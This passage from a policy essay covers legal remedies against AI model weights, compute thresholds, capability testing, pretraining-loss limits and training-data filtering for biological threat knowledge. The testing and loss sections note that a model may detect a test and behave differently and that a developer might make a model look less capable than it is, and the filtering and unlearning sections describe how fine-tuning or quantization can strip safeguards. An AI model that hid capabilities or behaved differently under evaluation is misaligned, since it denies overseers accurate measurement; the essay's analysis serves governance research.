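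In Germany, GEMA has since won a second case in the same court. On 31 July 2026 the judges barred the music generator Suno from reproducing certain songs, or training on them, without consent. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, the judges also ordered Suno to disclose related profits, but the ruling isn't final and damages are still undecided.

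Both Munich rulings may depend on what the EU's Court of Justice decides about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises that court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He accepts that training involves reproduction (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). But unlike the Munich judges, he considers that the mining exception generally permits it, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion doesn't bind the court, and he advised it not to answer the training questions because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Even if the court adopts his view, GEMA would still have an argument, because the exception lets developers keep their copies only for as long as text and data mining requires, and it is hard to see why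 a commercial chatbot would need to retain whole lyrics for that.

US courts haven't yet decided whether memorised text makes a model a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it straightforwardly. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. One difficulty is that a developer could make extraction harder by adding an output filter to a hosted service without changing the weights, but anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filter.

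### Whether weights contain personal data

European privacy regulators have had a similar argument about personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks names into tokens and stores mathematical relationships between them, which have no link to an individual person. Researchers could sometimes extract personal details, but the authority thought this might take disproportionate effort. On this view, people could demand access to or deletion of personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. The authority also concluded that a company could lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken privacy law in training it.

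The European Data Protection Board rejected a general answer in the opinion it adopted that December. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data directly and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They can ask for records of how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and for the results of tests of whether it can be extracted from the model.

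The Board's approach fits the evidence on memorisation better. Models reproduce novels, even though tokenisation breaks up a novel in the same way as a name. A politician's date of birth appears on thousands of pages and is probably in the weights of most large models, while a private person's address that appeared once probably isn't. But under this approach, a developer can't know in advance how a regulator will classify its model, and the classification may change as extraction methods improve.

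If a model was trained unlawfully but is anonymous, the Board says the violation should not affect its later use. If the weights contain personal data, the violation may make later use unlawful too, and another company that adopts the model should check how the developer obtained the data. National regulators can then impose a fine or a temporary restriction, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the entire dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate.

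### Paying, and deleting the files

The largest copyright settlement over AI, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, left the model untouched. The case concerned a library of more than 7 million pirated books, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, before legal fees. Most of the 7 million files brought no payment because the class covered only works that met conditions such as timely copyright registration. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to a companion article, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

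Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries and any copies of them. It did not have to withdraw or retrain a model. The authors gave up only their claims over past conduct and kept the right to sue over infringing outputs.

The models were left intact because the judge had found fault with the pirated library, not with the training. The authors also hadn't alleged that Anthropic's service gave users infringing copies. With evidence of such copies, a US judge would have more options. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. The second category might cover weights even if they aren't copies themselves. But destruction is discretionary, and few judges would be eager to destroy a model with millions of lawful users over a handful of memorised books.

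### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further in cases about personal data. Its best-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but for most of them it was on by default. The company used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face data it had derived without consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos.

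The FTC obtained similar terms in several later cases:

- **WW International (2022).** The company formerly called Weight Watchers had collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent. It had to destroy any algorithms built on the data and pay $1.5 million.
- **Ring (2023).** Employees and contractors of Amazon's doorbell camera company had viewed customers' private videos, some of which the company had used to train algorithms. Ring had to delete models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.
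- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

The FTC reasons that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. Deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with the product it had built from them. Deleting the weights as well is a better deterrent than a fine that a company can treat as a cost of doing business. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that the weights contain anyone's data.

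These orders came from settlements, though, so they didn't produce court rulings on how far the remedy extends. They also dealt with specialised products, whereas a frontier language model learns from millions of sources. Deleting such a model because one source was used unlawfully would be far out of proportion to most violations. Even replacing the larger Apertus model would mean repeating a three-month training run.

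### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data. The only fully reliable method is to retrain the model without that data. Developers can limit the retraining by planning ahead, for example by training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected part. This approach doesn't suit today's large language models, which learn from all their data together.

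Most proposed methods are therefore approximate. The developer fine-tunes the finished model to make the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve everything else. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when such models are quantized. People routinely quantize models, storing the weights with fewer digits, to run them on cheaper hardware. Models treated with methods designed to preserve usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After quantization to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them often cancelled the change.

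*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo et al., 2024) raises a more basic problem, which is that a method can remove information from a model's weights without preventing it from appearing in outputs, or the reverse. A model can also produce text about a person, or a picture resembling a famous character, by combining things it learned from other sources.

Unlearning may still be useful for a hosted service. If a US court asked only whether someone could easily extract a book, unlearning with an output filter might satisfy it. A privacy regulator applying the Board's test could reasonably demand more, because it must consider what a determined outsider could recover. Approximate unlearning isn't yet good enough for a regulator who thinks the data has to be gone.

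### Downloaded weights and dangerous capabilities

None of these remedies affects copies of the weights that others have already downloaded, and their effects on dangerous capabilities are mostly incidental.

| Remedy | Developer's own weights | Downloaded weights | Effect on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Unchanged | Unchanged | None directly, though future training may cost more |
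| Deleting the dataset | Unchanged | Unchanged | None in existing models |
| Deleting the model | Gone | Still usable | Lost to that developer until it trains a replacement |
| Unlearning | Altered | Old version still usable | Reduced only if the targeted data taught the capability |

Some of those who hold copies can still have legal duties. If the Munich ruling survives appeal and a court applies it to an open-weight model, a German company that hosts the model could itself be storing unlawful copies of lyrics. Under the Board's opinion, the company would also be expected to look into how the developer obtained personal data. A business with a known address has reason to comply, but a person running the model at home is unlikely to hear of these duties. The law would then mostly restrict the users who are easiest to find, who are probably not the ones most likely to misuse a model.

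Deleting a model does address the danger when the misused data is what makes the model harmful. Everalbum trained its facial recognition system on photos of people who hadn't agreed to it, and its product could identify people who might not want to be identified. Deleting the model removed both the unfair gain and some of the risk. A similar argument would apply to a biological AI model trained on stolen measurements of a dangerous virus.

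How dangerous a general-purpose model is does not depend on whether its training data was obtained lawfully. WW International had to destroy a diet app's algorithm that posed no threat of mass harm. A model that can find unknown software flaws could have learned entirely from licensed code, and then no data remedy would apply. If a developer had to delete such a model because it was trained on pirated novels, it could buy copies and train a replacement with much the same hacking ability.

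## Do compute thresholds pick out the dangerous models?

Compute thresholds are the usual way for a law to identify powerful models without testing them, but they are imprecise. A new dangerous capability tends to appear first in a model trained with a great deal of computation, so a threshold will probably cover that model. It is much less likely to cover models that reach the same capability a year or two later with less computation, and it can miss specialised models altogether.

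### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb from the first section, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, comes from counting operations. To predict one token, a computer performs about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. It then performs about four more for each weight to work out how to adjust the weights.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

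6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, needs an adjustment. It is a "mixture of experts", a model that splits most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The formula should count only the active weights, because the rest do no work on that token. V3 has 671 billion weights in total but only 37 billion active ones, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

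6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while V3's is about a third of it. Counting all of V3's weights by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

An auditor who doesn't know the number of tokens can estimate compute by multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' speed. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pretraining. At their top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips would have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The formula's answer implies that they ran at about 35% of top speed. An auditor who guessed 50% would get 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a large error that wouldn't change V3's legal position.

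The EU's presumption of systemic risk would cover Llama but not V3, a split that doesn't match the models' abilities. In DeepSeek's own tests, they scored almost the same on a broad exam of general knowledge (88.5% for V3 and 88.6% for Llama), and V3 did much better on competition mathematics (90.2% against 73.8%).

### The thresholds in law

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a Washington think tank. Congress has enacted none, but several proposals are circulating, including a draft bill written by Anthropic, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The last three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

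| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Presumption of systemic risk; the provider must test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | Reports on new models and serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
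| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, and over $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government on training, security and test results |
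| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Draft | Classification as a frontier model |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | For blocking a model, a judgment that it is dangerous; MONITOR also requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law | A federal regulator could stop the model |

A US rule on exporting weights, since rescinded, also used the 10²⁶ line.

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. It could therefore do this for a model like DeepSeek-V3, but it would have to justify the decision itself. California's threshold is part of its definition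 of a frontier model, and the state has no comparable power to add a model below it.

Both laws count computation beyond pretraining. The EU total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither total includes the computation used to run the finished model.

Executive Order 14110 set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as strings of DNA letters or protein building blocks. These models need far less compute than a chatbot. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That was ten times the order's biological threshold, but a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the order's general one.

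To apply the lower threshold, an official had to know what the training data contained as well as how much computation the developer had used. The word "primarily" also left a gap. A developer could train a general model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and spend 5% of them on genomes without having to report anything, even though those 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations would be 45 times the biological threshold. A rule that counted only the operations spent on biological data would close this gap, but officials would need a reliable record of the data mix, which developers seldom publish.

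### Why legislators use compute

The best argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before training starts. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips months ahead and decide how many tokens to train on, so it already knows roughly how much compute the model will need. A regulator can ask for notice at that point, before there are any weights to steal or publish.

Compute is also easy to check, at least when the company cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that cloud providers already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Software that examines such signals has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise a training run, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. Ansari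 also notes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

Finally, a high threshold exempts small developers. If a leading chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. Few universities or small companies would spend even $14 million on one model.

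A well-funded start-up might, though, and the main industry objection rests on this. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's line. He is right that 10²⁵ is no longer an extraordinary amount of compute. But his figure for the leading models is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed a few days later.

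### Frontier models under 10²⁶

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated Claude's training compute. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply there points out that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

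This is a serious problem for the 10²⁶ threshold. Most of the 2026 Claude models would not count as frontier models in California, even though they were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model when it released the others. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold probably works better, but Kaplan's figure doesn't show how many Claude models are above it, since many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

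It also makes large training runs easier to hide. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed above. Just 2,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ in the same time, on roughly a tenth of the power. backslashN thinks this is bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, and the arithmetic supports that view. If 10²⁵ operations become enough for a dangerous model, inspectors will have to find many more sites, and much smaller ones.

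### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better training methods, model designs and data. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, after *t* years it takes 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ. It reaches 10²⁵ when 6ᵗ = 10:

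*t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

So a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would fall below the EU's threshold about 15 months later, around March 2028. After another 15 months, it would need only 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, the first drop would take 25 months.

The sixfold figure is an average over many models and may not apply equally at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer trying to reproduce a frontier capability on a small budget would then gain less from the frontier's discoveries than the average suggests. This probably makes little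 difference between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP, since both are large runs, but it matters more when extrapolating down to runs that a single laboratory could afford.

Legislators use compute thresholds for two purposes, and one number can't serve both as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as companies train larger ones. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason, since frontier training compute has been doubling about every six months. But a threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability should fall. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ in 2026 would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in 2028. Raising the EU's threshold would also exempt most of the 2026 Claude models from the presumption, which is very unlikely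 to be the intention.

For biological and cyber misuse, the second purpose matters more, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after other companies release better ones. A threshold that rises with the frontier can still give governments time, since it ensures that someone examines the first models with a new capability before cheaper ones arrive. Governments could use those months to fix software flaws or tighten controls on laboratory supplies.

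### Gains that training compute doesn't show

Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Other developments change how much capability a model gains from each operation, or add capability after the compute has been counted.

**Reinforcement learning** is a stage of training in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the gap is roughly a generation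 of models.

EU and Californian law count computation spent on reinforcement learning, but the usual formula doesn't estimate it well because a model may generate many attempts that the developer then throws away. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and learning from it takes about six. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made and how many the developer used for training.

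**Inference** is the computation used to run a finished model. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. Even heavy inference can use far less computation than training. DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce a token, so a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁸, less than 1/400,000 of the operations used to train it.

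Ansari worries more about inference than about the other gaps because it requires no further training. A regulator could correctly count every training operation, conclude that the model was below the threshold, and still miss what someone could do with it by using more compute on each attempt. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviewed imposes a duty on inference.

A developer can benefit from computation it didn't perform by starting from someone else's weights, taking components from an existing model, expanding a small model into a larger one or distilling another model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A company could use a tenth of V3's training compute to make it better at hacking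 without becoming a provider under this test.

Compute thresholds still have some use despite these gaps. Ansari considers them a reasonable way to pick out models for closer examination, but not enough to regulate AI on their own. That seems right, particularly because the same methods are also available for models above the threshold. The most capable models generally combine a lot of pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, so a large training run is still good reason to examine a model closely, though a small run is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

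### Testing the finished weights

A regulator could test models for dangerous capabilities directly, however much computation their training took. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical biological test in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in making a weapon, some with access to the model and some without. Researchers then measure how much access raises the success rate. If 10% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the model has tripled their chances.

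The main advantage of regulating weights rather than data is being able to test a model's capabilities directly. A dataset has no capabilities to test until someone trains a model on it. A researcher could train a trial model on the dataset and test that, but the result would depend on the trial model's size and the other data used to train it. A larger model might learn something that the trial model missed.

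However, testing can find a capability only after the model has it. By the time of the test, a thief could steal the weights, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks. Testing partly trained versions would help, but fine-tuning or better tools could still add the capability later. Tests can also delay a release, whereas a compute threshold lets a developer plan for its duties before training begins.

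A test that finds a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model helps novices succeed, it has the capability, but if it doesn't, the testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, warned that capability tests were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them.

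Tests also go out of date. MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, separated good models from poor ones in 2020, when the best language model scored 43.9%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so even a model with perfect knowledge wouldn't score much above 93%. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A law that set a passing score on MMLU would now treat nearly all leading models alike.

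One answer is to combine many tests. The explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, and new tests can join the index as old ones stop being useful. But a general index doesn't directly measure danger. A specialised biological model would score badly because it can't answer most of the questions, and a model that is excellent at law and mathematics would score well whether or not it could help with a virus.

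Legislators could base the trigger on predicted harm instead of compute. Under a draft of Anthropic's proposal for Congress, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This standard is much closer to what the public cares about than a count of operations. But somebody would still have to predict the harm from test results, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably contest the prediction.

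A capability trigger can sometimes apply before a model is finished. Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A document published one day earlier had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of research. Such forecasts allow earlier action, but outsiders can't easily check them, so they would be hard to use in a law with fines.

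### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed pretraining loss as a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. A tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, then averages the results. The average, also called log-perplexity, would be zero for a perfect predictor.

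Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well their models do this. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens is about 50%.

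One clear advantage of loss over compute is that it reflects efficiency. If a better method lets a developer reach a loss of 0.69 with a tenth of the computation, a limit on loss still applies at the same point, even if the run now falls below a compute threshold. Developers can also forecast the loss of a large run, so a regulator would not have to wait for the finished weights.

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A regulator watching only the largest training runs could easily have missed this change. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little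 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which these loss figures leave out.

Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's figures in response, but objects to basing a limit on loss alone, because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the response, a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also discover better training methods while the limit was in place, which could produce a sudden jump in capability if it were later lifted.

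Larsen, Lifland and Westover share these concerns in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They think that later training alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because even a temporary limit would slow progress and could be the start of a broader standard. Their argument is persuasive if the limit is a first step, but less so if governments adopt it and conclude that they have dealt with the problem.

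Loss is also hard to compare fairly across models. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.7, and another splits it into 182 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 91, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks much more advanced by loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this.

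Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on text with that letter would be infinite. Auditors would spot this immediately, but a developer might find subtler ways to make a model look less capable than it is. The test text also has to stay secret, because a model could memorise it and get a misleadingly good score.

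Regulators could learn little about a model's particular dangers from its loss, even if they had an accurate figure. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and a model trained only on genomes would have a high loss on OpenAI's code but would still be useful for designing a virus. Loss is therefore more useful for pacing general AI development than for finding models that could help someone develop a weapon.

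### Rules based on the developer

Legislators can also base duties on the company instead of the model. California and New York already do this in part, by adding a $500 million revenue test to the compute threshold. If a law applied to every model from a large developer, it would cover Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ FLOP. Revenue is easy to check from accounts, and a company can't reduce it by finding a more efficient training method.

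But revenue is a poor guide to who can build something dangerous. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products yet would be exempt, as would a university group with a powerful biological model. A test based on total computing capacity or AI research spending would be better, although it would probably still exempt the university group.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting all of a company's computation. Each company would record every job on its chips, including experiments, reinforcement learning and work for customers, and publish the totals. Regulators could then limit the share that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example disclosures, that share is 66% without a limit and 20% with one. This approach would count much of the computation that a threshold for a single training run leaves out. It would also require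 much more trust or inspection, because a company could label capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

California may instead cover more companies. Recommendations published in November 2026 call for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Universal standards would remove the need to choose a compute threshold, but they would impose costs on thousands of companies whose models pose no unusual danger, unless the duties were very light for most of them.

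It would be more practical to use a fairly low compute threshold only to decide who must notify the regulator and test a model, and to base the expensive duties on the test results. Sacks's concern about small companies would then matter less, because crossing the threshold would commit a start-up to a round of testing rather than a full compliance programme. The regulator would also need the power to call in models below the threshold, as the Commission can, and a separate, lower threshold for biological models, as in Executive Order 14110.

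## Does removing dangerous data keep a model from becoming dangerous?

A compute threshold ignores the data a model was trained on. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argued in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that this data is a better guide to danger than compute. In their view, a model becomes harmful only when it is combined with particular data and put to a particular use. Their extreme example is a model with trillions of weights trained only on Shakespeare, which might never be able to reason about designing a chemical weapon, however much compute its training took.

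Gupta and colleagues also gave examples of small models beating large ones. UniLSeg, which has 170 million weights, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a test of outlining objects in pictures, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. With suitable fine-tuning, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights answered questions better than GPT-3.5, which was otherwise well ahead of it. They suggested that a model needs a minimum size to become fluent in the language of a subject, and that above that size better data helps more than extra weights.

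These examples show that a model's size is a poor predictor of its performance on narrow tasks. They are much weaker evidence that training data is a good predictor of how dangerous a model will be, because the two image models also differed in design and none of the tasks was dangerous. Several teams have now run a better test, in which they train two otherwise identical models on the same amount of text after removing the dangerous material from one of the datasets.

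### Filtering out biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce language models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They filtered the training data in two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% contained too few to matter and stayed in.
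2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team removed those that scored above a set level.

The whole process took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the language model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged. This version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed to about 5%.

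The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Each received 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models got as much training as the unfiltered one.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but closely related to biological weapons. A test-taker could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test that measured the probability the model assigned to each option without showing it the options together.

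On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test they did worse than the unfiltered model but still got some questions right, perhaps by using clues in the answers. The filter did not measurably harm common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

This is good evidence that filtering can remove factual knowledge, but the models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original benchmark. They didn't test whether a model could plan an experiment or help someone solve a problem in the laboratory, which is closer to what worries governments.

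### Comparison with safeguards added later

The usual alternative is to train a model on everything and add safeguards afterwards, such as teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a stronger safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the model to scramble its internal calculations when the subject is dangerous and leave them unchanged otherwise.

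The two methods worked about equally well against ordinary questions but differed greatly in tamper resistance. When the team fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology text it had filtered out, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier post-training safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

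Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, but the effect of filtering did not weaken. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

Circuit breaking combined with extra training against attacks protected models better than filtering did on multiple-choice questions when testers interfered directly with the models' internal calculations. Models with both kinds of protection did best overall.

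The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with incorrect biology, by adding documents that a language model had rewritten to be false. They expected this to make the models harder to retrain, but it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions, possibly because the models still learned the vocabulary from the false documents.

Filtering also seems better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge, but can't work out a precise scientific fact from general text. If so, filtering is a more promising safeguard against weapons knowledge than against abuse or bias, the problems many developers originally adopted it to address.

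Many leading developers say that they filter training data for safety. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no company had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. A regulator who wanted to give credit for filtering would need that information.

### Larger models and labelling errors

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

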